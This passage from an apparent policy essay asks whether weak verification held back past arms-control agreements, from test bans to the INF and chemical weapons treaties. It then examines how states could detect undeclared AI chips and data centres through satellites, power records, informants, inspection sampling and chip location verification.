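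Technical work on a full ban continued without a treaty. From 1976, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent twenty years working out how countries could share seismic data. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe the role of Norway's seismological institute in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Negotiators therefore had a design for sharing seismic data to work from when talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in Geneva in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had stopped testing.

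Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ended in August 1996 without the required consensus, and supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections, which Washington had sought from Moscow for years.

The treaty's International Monitoring System detects seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that operates the system, reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are certified and running. The system can identify explosions of about 0.5 kilotons or more, a tenth of the yield the Geneva experts aimed to identify in 1958. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, conducted between 2006 and 2017. Because North Korea was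 willing to announce the tests, the prospect of detection did not deter it.

The treaty enters into force only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needs a two-thirds majority in favour. Opponents argued that other states could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test again to be sure its ageing weapons worked. Better monitoring can address the first objection, but it gives senators who want to keep the right to test no reason to support the treaty.

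Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, as the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Fist calls it a great success that no signatory has tested since the treaty opened for signature. The record is impressive, but the three that never signed are also the only states that have openly tested in that time.

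Even the claim about signatories is now disputed. In February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a secret decoupled test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020, which China denies. The monitoring system recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below its threshold, and the CTBTO says it cannot confidently determine their cause from that data alone. Liang reports that NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive too. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

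An inspection might settle the question, but nobody can order one until the treaty is in force, and both the accuser and the accused are among the states keeping it from taking effect. Until then, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends voluntary confidence-building measures at the old test sites. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, the problem RAND's physicists raised in 1959.

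### How much detection mattered

Poor detection limited what governments could agree on most between 1959 and 1963, when American officials greatly overestimated how many tests they would miss. Better science then might have reduced the number of inspections enough to make a full ban worth fighting for in the Senate, but it might equally have left Kennedy with a verifiable treaty that the Joint Chiefs opposed. After the late 1960s, the case that poor detection was what prevented a full ban is weak, since the ban took almost thirty more years to negotiate and, another thirty years later, is still not in force.

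A narrower version of Fist's claim is better supported. Governments would probably not have agreed on a full ban in 1996 without a credible way to detect underground tests, and after two decades of preparation they did not have to invent one when the politics changed. Vela shows that funding can transform a small technical field within a few years. But Vela began after the test-ban talks did, and the first large study of the method that would have helped most came out in the same year that those talks produced only a partial ban.

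## Was verification what held back other arms agreements?

Governments have also negotiated over missiles, warships, biological weapons and nuclear reactors, and advocates of AI verification cite some of that history too. The question in each case is whether verification was the binding constraint, meaning the only missing condition for an agreement.

### How to recognise a binding constraint

If poor verification was holding governments back, there should be deals that both sides wanted and had largely settled, except for how to check them. An agreement should then follow fairly soon after the checking improves. Evidence against this explanation would include agreements that governments signed even though nobody could check them, and agreements that they rejected or abandoned even though the checks worked.

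The reasons governments give for failed arms agreements are poor evidence, because inspection is a convenient pretext. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and look worse for it. Gleason (2024) found that verification was often blamed for stalled talks on limiting weapons in space when political and strategic disagreements had done more to stall them.

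### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the American report behind the plan had warned that inspection alone would not be enough while national governments were free to exploit atomic energy. Diplomats at the United Nations argued over where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

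Verification was not the only obstacle to the Baruch Plan. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and was already building its own. Better instruments would not have settled whether the controls or the disarmament had to come first.

Two attempts to limit long-range missiles are better evidence that verification mattered. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. In private, American officials decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either, but they saw no other way to check compliance. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which included no inspections. American satellites could count missile silos and submarines but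 not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. Coe and Vaynman conclude that satellites made the agreement possible.

Satellites clearly shaped what SALT I covered, but they may not have been the only thing missing in 1964. The first American spy satellite had returned film in 1960, although later ones were much better. The Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up. Both obstacles disappeared in the same eight years, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that the Nixon administration wanted its 1972 treaty on missile defences to serve several purposes at once, and that gaining an advantage can be one of them.

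### The scanner arrived after the treaty

AI verification advocates' favourite example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not check this reliably because the missiles sat on launchers that crews could move at night.

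A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, was associated with both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked the same from outside, but their second stages differed in size. To tell them apart, the United States used CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar, which measured the second stage's length and diameter through the closed canister. The scan showed little else about the design. Tim Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that this machine "actually enabled" the treaty.

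The dates do not fit that claim. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. The inspection protocol gave inspectors the right to install "non-damaging image producing equipment" at the factory gate. According to an official history, engineers installed the X-ray system in January 1990, more than two years after the signing. Both documents are on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

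Even then the scanner did not start work at once. On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and Soviet officials refused to send it through the scanner because they did not accept that the machine was ready. American inspectors watched the railcar for eight days before the Soviets took it away and sent out two more without scans. Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. The scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. By then the treaty had operated for almost two years without it, while inspectors relied on tape measures, their eyes and a right to look inside canisters eight times a year.

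The changes before the signing were mostly political. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". In August 1986 the Soviet leadership debated inspections of its conventional forces, and Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, objected that the Americans would see how weak and disorganised some divisions were. The politicians, who had concluded that the army was hiding incompetence more than military secrets, outvoted him. By October the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspection of missiles in principle, according to a negotiating history in *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

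The Americans then had second thoughts about their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to sites with no connection to missiles, such as a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections. Both governments eventually accepted limited inspections, with continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side.

The engineering still helped. The Pentagon asked Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, and Sandia was working on specific designs by 1986. Its test site became the prototype for the gate at Votkinsk, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. Toivanen found in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* that this preparation was useful only after a delay, because the methods existed before the negotiators raised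 the subject and so were available when the politics shifted. A design that American experts could explain probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept monitoring. This supports early research, although a scanner that had only been promised was enough for the agreement.

### How openness can prevent an agreement

The retreat from "anytime, anywhere" illustrates Coe and Vaynman's main argument about why rivals fail to limit arms. They reason that arms races are expensive, so two rivals should be able to save money by agreeing on roughly the balance of power that a race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying.

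In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. In each period, a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, A can deter cheating if

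[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that A discovers B's cheating, either by detecting the effort or because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, times the largest reward A could offer for compliance and then withdraw. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

A state that can break out faster has to be monitored more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort by B has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, A needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting it. If B can arm twice as fast, so that its chance of success is 20 percent, A needs at least a 63 percent chance of detecting the effort.

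Sometimes A's own satellites and spies are good enough to check B's compliance, and they can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, B has to open up to inspectors. But this also helps A in a war or an arms race, since inspectors may learn where to aim missiles or which officials are disloyal. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this, so it refuses to open up that far. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement with inspections is possible only if B can open up enough to reassure A without endangering itself.

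Suppose A needs a 63 percent chance of detecting a violation, but ordinary inspections become too dangerous for B once they provide a 50 percent chance. More cameras of the same kind would not help, because they would expose more of B's secrets as they raised the chance of detection. A tool that shows only whether B is complying could reach 63 percent while exposing less than ordinary inspections do at 50 percent. Such tools could therefore matter more than ones that reveal more. The main exception is a better satellite, which can be used without the permission of the state being observed.

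Naval agreements between the world wars fit the model well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies or newspapers would notice it. They could not monitor armies and air forces that way. France insisted on inspections, but Britain feared that these would reveal how weak its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

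Iraq, a more painful example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion is bold because, by their own account, the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and proof that he had disarmed might not have stopped it.

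The model's assumptions also bias it towards treating verification as the obstacle. Without a trade-off, its two states always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, because the model assumes that monitoring costs nothing and that each state acts as a single decision-maker who knows what a race would cost. It therefore shows how verification can block a deal that both states would otherwise make, but it can't show how often such deals exist.

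### Germs, chemicals and reactors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Governments signed it anyway, so poor verification did not prevent agreement, though it did make cheating easier. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, then built an enormous secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

From 1995, diplomats worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. American officials had also resisted routine inspections during the 1990s, mainly to protect the US biodefence programme, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. The protocol is close to a pure case of the trade-off, since the same government considered it both too weak and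 too revealing.

Negotiators on chemical weapons faced a similar problem and got further. In 1984 the office of the US defence secretary wanted to propose unimpeded inspections of military and government sites, but the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected to offering access that the United States could not accept itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for routine inspections of declared sites. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but the host may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

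This compromise made the convention easier to accept, though it also helped that both superpowers had decided to give up their chemical weapons. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. International investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in the convention's first 25 years no member demanded an inspection of a suspicious site.

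Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states declared. Iraq accepted these inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the Gulf War in 1991. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes repeated failures to find undeclared facilities, though all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

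After Iraq, the agency gained wider access and began taking environmental samples, under an additional agreement that states could choose to sign. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency now compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, including news reports and other governments. Governments had accepted weak verification for two decades because they wanted the treaty, and improved it after a scandal. Inspectors did worst at finding what a state had not declared, which is a sobering precedent for AI.

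### Good inspections did not save START

Efforts to limit long-range nuclear weapons after the Cold War suggest that verification was not usually what held back arms agreements, since detailed inspections had already been agreed for these weapons. The START treaty of 1991 had a 74-page inspection protocol, and inspectors could look at the front of a missile to count the objects that carry its warheads. Two years later the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut warheads further and also provided for inspections. It never took effect, and the parties abandoned it in 2002, around the time the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

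New START, signed in 2010, lasted longer. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Both governments still knew how to count missiles when the treaty expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues note that nothing has replaced it.

The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. Its inspections had ended in 2001, so better monitoring might have settled some of the facts sooner. But Mayhew and colleagues draw a diplomatic lesson, that states should raise suspected violations early and in private, before public accusations become policy.

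### Warheads as a test case

Nuclear warheads are an extreme example of the trade-off between verification and secrecy. An inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to confirm it is real could learn how to build one. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by covering missiles and launchers, with no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. If agreements were held back by a lack of verification tools that reveal less, progress on those tools should have made new agreements possible.

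Inspectors were already using a simple version under the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how they held radiation detectors up to closed canisters at former SS-20 bases to check that each contained an SS-25. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of radiation.

Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead takes more detailed measurements, which can reveal secret design information. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, sealed systems that take the measurement, compare it with agreed criteria and display only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on prototypes between 1996 and 2002. Both sides have to trust the system, but the host fears that it will leak the design, and the inspector fears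 that the host has rigged it to show a pass.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement true without revealing anything else. The inspector picks a reference warhead from a deployed missile, where a fake would be very unlikely. Neutrons then pass through the reference and through the object under inspection into separate sets of detectors, where they leave tiny bubbles.

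The pattern of bubbles would reveal the warhead's design, so the host secretly loads the opposite pattern into the detectors beforehand. If a real warhead should add 300 bubbles at some point, the host starts that detector with 700. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, which tells the inspector nothing about its design. A fake that added 500 bubbles would bring the total to 1,200. To prevent the host from preparing detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which object. A cheating host has at best an even chance of passing one round, and about one chance in a thousand of passing ten.

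Researchers have since developed other methods. Hamel, of Sandia, lists the Princeton approach alongside one from MIT and a Sandia device that compares two objects. No treaty has used any of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* recounts that the United States and Russia discussed monitoring warhead dismantlement in the 1990s. The two countries were not close to an agreement on it when the 2014 proposal appeared, the same year Russia annexed Crimea.

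This is strong evidence that a tool for protecting secrets is not enough to produce an agreement. It is weaker evidence that such a tool is useless, because neither government had a pending deal in which to use it. Laboratory methods also still have to be turned into equipment that two rival militaries would trust.

### Interests and domestic politics

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher argues that domestic politics is a bigger obstacle to arms agreements than verification. People who disagree about an adversary's intentions will also disagree about how much verification is enough, so better instruments may only change what they argue about. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves argue over how much is enough only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, both governments could adopt whatever level satisfied the most suspicious hawk.

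That works for hawks who worry about cheating, but not for those who want the weapon, as the Joint Chiefs did in the 1963 test-ban debate. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's 2026 summary, she argues that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF talks under Gorbachev seem to be an example.

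Colin Gray was more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that states accept meaningful arms limits only when they are friendly enough to have little need for them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a similar case, and adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet germ programme and the end of New START support this view. But SALT I and the naval treaties limited weapons that serious rivals cared about, so Gray's rule is too strong.

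Verification has most clearly affected what governments limit and how intrusive the rules are. SALT I is the best candidate for an agreement that better monitoring made possible, but the Soviet Union's interests had also changed. The failed biological weapons protocol and the inspections in Iraq suggest that more selective verification tools could sometimes matter a great deal, provided both sides want what the agreement would give them.

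| Case | What governments wanted | What they could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Limits on large warships | Shipbuilding, through spies and the press | Signed without inspections; broke down in the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy, on conflicting terms | Little without inspectors, whose powers were in dispute | No agreement |
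| Missile freeze, 1964 | The US wanted current numbers frozen; the Soviet Union was behind | Too little without inspections | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | A cap on missile launchers | Silos and submarines, by satellite | Signed without inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A complete ban | Very little | Signed; the Soviet Union cheated; the US rejected a protocol in 2001 |
| Nuclear safeguards, from 1970 | No new nuclear-armed states | Mostly declared sites until the 1990s | Iraq hid a programme; the rules became stronger |
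| INF Treaty, 1987 | Elimination of a class of missiles | Bases and factory gates; X-rays only from 1990 | Signed before the scanner existed on site; collapsed in 2019 |
| START treaties, 1991–2026 | Limits on long-range missiles and their warheads | Launchers and warhead counts, by satellite and inspection | START II never took effect; New START expired without a successor |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | The US wanted proof of disarmament and a new regime; Saddam wanted to survive | Many sites, but palaces and security offices only with difficulty | No lasting agreement; war |
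| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A complete ban | Declared sites, and suspicious ones on demand | Declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; Syria cheated |
| Warhead authentication | No firm demand from both nuclear powers | Whether a warhead is genuine, in principle without revealing its design | No treaty has used it |

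## Can a state find another state's AI chips?

Iraq let inspectors into its declared nuclear sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and an AI agreement could fail the same way. Suppose state B has promised state A not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It declares 500,000 H100-equivalents and lets inspectors monitor every one. If B has another 100,000 undeclared, it can break the limit in about 29 days. The inspectors' findings about the declared chips would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the violation, and they could even do harm if state A relaxed because of them.

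A can miss some of the chips in B's territory, as long as it is confident that they are too few for B to break the rule before A can respond. A hundred undeclared H100s, for example, would need almost 80 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so A could ignore them.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside those facilities. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the drafters had focused more on monitored chips than on new or hidden ones. They then asked which problem would become unmanageable first if a violation required fewer and fewer chips.

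Verification works well for monitored chips, because inspectors check each chip on site and can cut power to the whole building as a last resort. A lower limit makes this more expensive but still workable. Verification also works for new chips, because so few factories make them that governments could halt production if tracking broke down. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If simpler chips became good enough for a violation, a secret factory might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

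Hidden chips become harder to find as the facilities holding them shrink, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They don't conclude that most research should go to this problem, since progress may be harder to make than on the other two sub-problems. They are optimistic about monitored and new chips only on the assumption that the measures are in place and working, and they leave open how China and the United States would confirm this about each other.

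### How many chips are unaccounted for

According to Epoch AI data reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip is much less useful than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the stock, about 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites and used only public information, so a government that tried harder would find more.

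Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Even so, a million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. But they would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so B could hardly hide them all in one place.

Better records would lower the bound, but they would have to be very accurate. An inspector can estimate the hidden stock by subtracting scrapped chips and those in known facilities from the number ever made. But a 2 percent error in a total of 20.2 million is about 400,000 chips, enough to break the limit in roughly a week. So A's estimate of the hidden stock could be far too uncertain to rely on, even if its count of all chips were nearly right.

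### Searching for the buildings

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which becomes heat. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing the heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment stands out in a satellite image. One state can take these images without the other's permission, which makes satellites the most useful first filter.

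Satellite images become unreliable for finding data centres below about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from Joshua Clymer, who built a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images. But the physical explanation is convincing. At 1 MW, operators use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, so the cooling equipment doesn't distinguish a data centre from other buildings.

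Among the proposals in the comparison, hard limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s it would take to exceed each limit in about 290 days, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, and what an observer might notice.

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Signs outside the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant |
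| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, common on commercial buildings |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. The limit will also have to tighten as algorithms improve. If 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 10^26, the parties have to lower the limit tenfold, and the facility they are looking for becomes a tenth the size. Faster chips fit the same computing power into a smaller building. Methods for training over slow connections could let B spread 10,000 chips over ten sites, each too small for satellites to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether a ban on some kinds of research could slow this trend, but nobody knows how much time it would gain.

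Electricity records offer another way to search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand barely changes. However, demand is also steady at smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 10 MW, the number of sites to check is still manageable. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary American businesses have similar demand. A would also need B's power companies to hand over their records, and B could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity.

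Other sensors have narrower uses. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the outside of a building, and B can close its airspace. Intercepting internet traffic helps little because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on cables inside the facility. Instruments that pick up vibration from fans and compressors could help confirm that a suspected bunker is in use, but they have to be close to it, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

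All of this gets harder if B deliberately hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody can rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000. Such a facility could break the 10^26 limit in one to ten months. So remote sensing alone is not enough to verify even the fairly loose limit in the example.

### What insiders and spies can add

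Chips may be easy to hide from satellites, but a large secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. The parties to an agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers, give inspectors the right to interview staff, and watch for AI researchers who suddenly change jobs or stop publishing. Intelligence agencies could also recruit informants or search sales records and building permits.

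An insider is more likely to expose a site when more people are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1 percent chance of exposing the site in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 insiders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With ten, it is below 10 percent. So relying on insiders also works less well for smaller facilities. It may work even less well in a state that can pick loyal staff and threaten their families, because the insiders' decisions are then not independent.

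Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, A would have a seven in eight chance of finding it. But an underground site with its own generators would be hidden from both satellites and power records, so A would have to rely mainly on informants. How well intelligence agencies would do in practice is not publicly known, and this is probably the largest uncertainty about hidden chips.

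### Following new chips from the factory

Hidden chips are so difficult to find that it makes sense to stop more of them from disappearing. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a register would list each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until its installation in a monitored facility. Governments would refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and shut down any factory that inspectors can't track. This is practical because the chip supply chain is concentrated.

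Tracking has three main gaps. It starts too late to cover the 20 million chips already made. Thieves or smugglers can divert chips in transit, and the fewer chips a violation requires, the easier it is to steal enough. A state could also refuse to let foreigners into its chip factories. The scheme's answer is to halt production there, but that would require the state's cooperation.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. A delivery record shows only where a chip was on the day it arrived, so someone has to check that it is still there.

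### How many inspections are enough?

Inspectors could visit a random sample of the places where chips are supposed to be. Suppose a fraction *f* of those places is in violation. One random visit misses the violation with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* visits all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one place in a thousand is in violation, *f* is 0.1 percent, and a thousand visits have a 63 percent chance of finding a violation. For 90 percent confidence, 0.999^*n* has to fall to 0.1, so *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.999), or about 2,300. In general, 90 percent confidence takes about 2.3 / *f* visits. Inspectors need about 230 visits if one place in a hundred is in violation, and about 23,000 if one in ten thousand is.

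The International Atomic Energy Agency makes roughly 3,000 inspections a year, so an international body could realistically make 2,300. By the formula, the 10,000 visits a year that Tim Fist's team thinks necessary would give the same confidence of finding a violation as rare as one place in 4,300. If each visit checked one chip chosen at random from 20 million, inspectors could detect the loss of about 4,600. B would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP with that many chips, so a programme of this size would be fairly demanding for the limit in the example, but much too small for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

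In practice an inspector would count a whole room of chips at once, and the result would depend on how B cheated. If B took a few chips from every site, the first careful count would expose it. If B emptied one site out of 2,000, inspectors would have to visit 1,800 of them to have a 90 percent chance of choosing the right one. (The formula gives an even larger number here, because it allows inspectors to visit the same place twice.)

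The formula also assumes that a visit to the right place always reveals the violation. If inspectors noticed it only half the time, they would need twice as many visits. If B knew when they were coming, it could borrow chips from another site for the day, and extra visits would help very little.

Above all, inspectors can only sample from a list, so sampling can reveal that declared chips are missing but can't reveal a data centre that B never declared. Inspectors could add every large building in the country to the list, but if one building in a million hid a cluster, they would need 2.3 million visits. They need satellites, power records and informants to identify a few suspicious buildings, and the right to enter them at short notice.

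### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could replace many routine visits. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be farther away than the speed of light multiplied by half that time.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time, light travels 1,500 kilometres in a vacuum and about 1,000 kilometres in optical fibre, where it moves at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed. A verifier who suspects that the owner has a faster link than fibre, such as a chain of radio relays, should use 1,500 kilometres.

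Delays along the way can only make the chip appear further off than it is. A chip in its declared location might therefore fail the test because its network is slow, but a distant chip's reply can't arrive faster than light would. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Shenzhen. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because much of southern China lies within 1,000 kilometres of Hanoi. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

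Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal makes that round trip through fibre in a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be nearby and even tiny delays reduce the accuracy. Twenty miles is easily enough to show which country a chip is in, except near a border, but it can't tell neighbouring data centres apart.

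The method has other weaknesses. It doesn't show who is using a chip, so a company in a permitted country could rent computing power to a customer in a forbidden one. It depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and a capable state might be able to fake a chip's location. A chip that stops responding may be stolen, broken or switched off, so the parties need a rule for what happens next, probably a prompt visit. And if B never registered a chip, no one will know to contact it. Location verification tracks known chips, and it helps with hidden ones only by showing how many known chips are unaccounted for.

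Nvidia already offers its customers something close to this for free, and they can use it in export audits by the US government. Its Fleet Intelligence service, introduced in 2025, runs a small program on the server that Nvidia says sends data about the chips to a cloud service and checks their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, and that it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

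The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in the world. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say which models it would cover. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100s.

### The Chip Security Act

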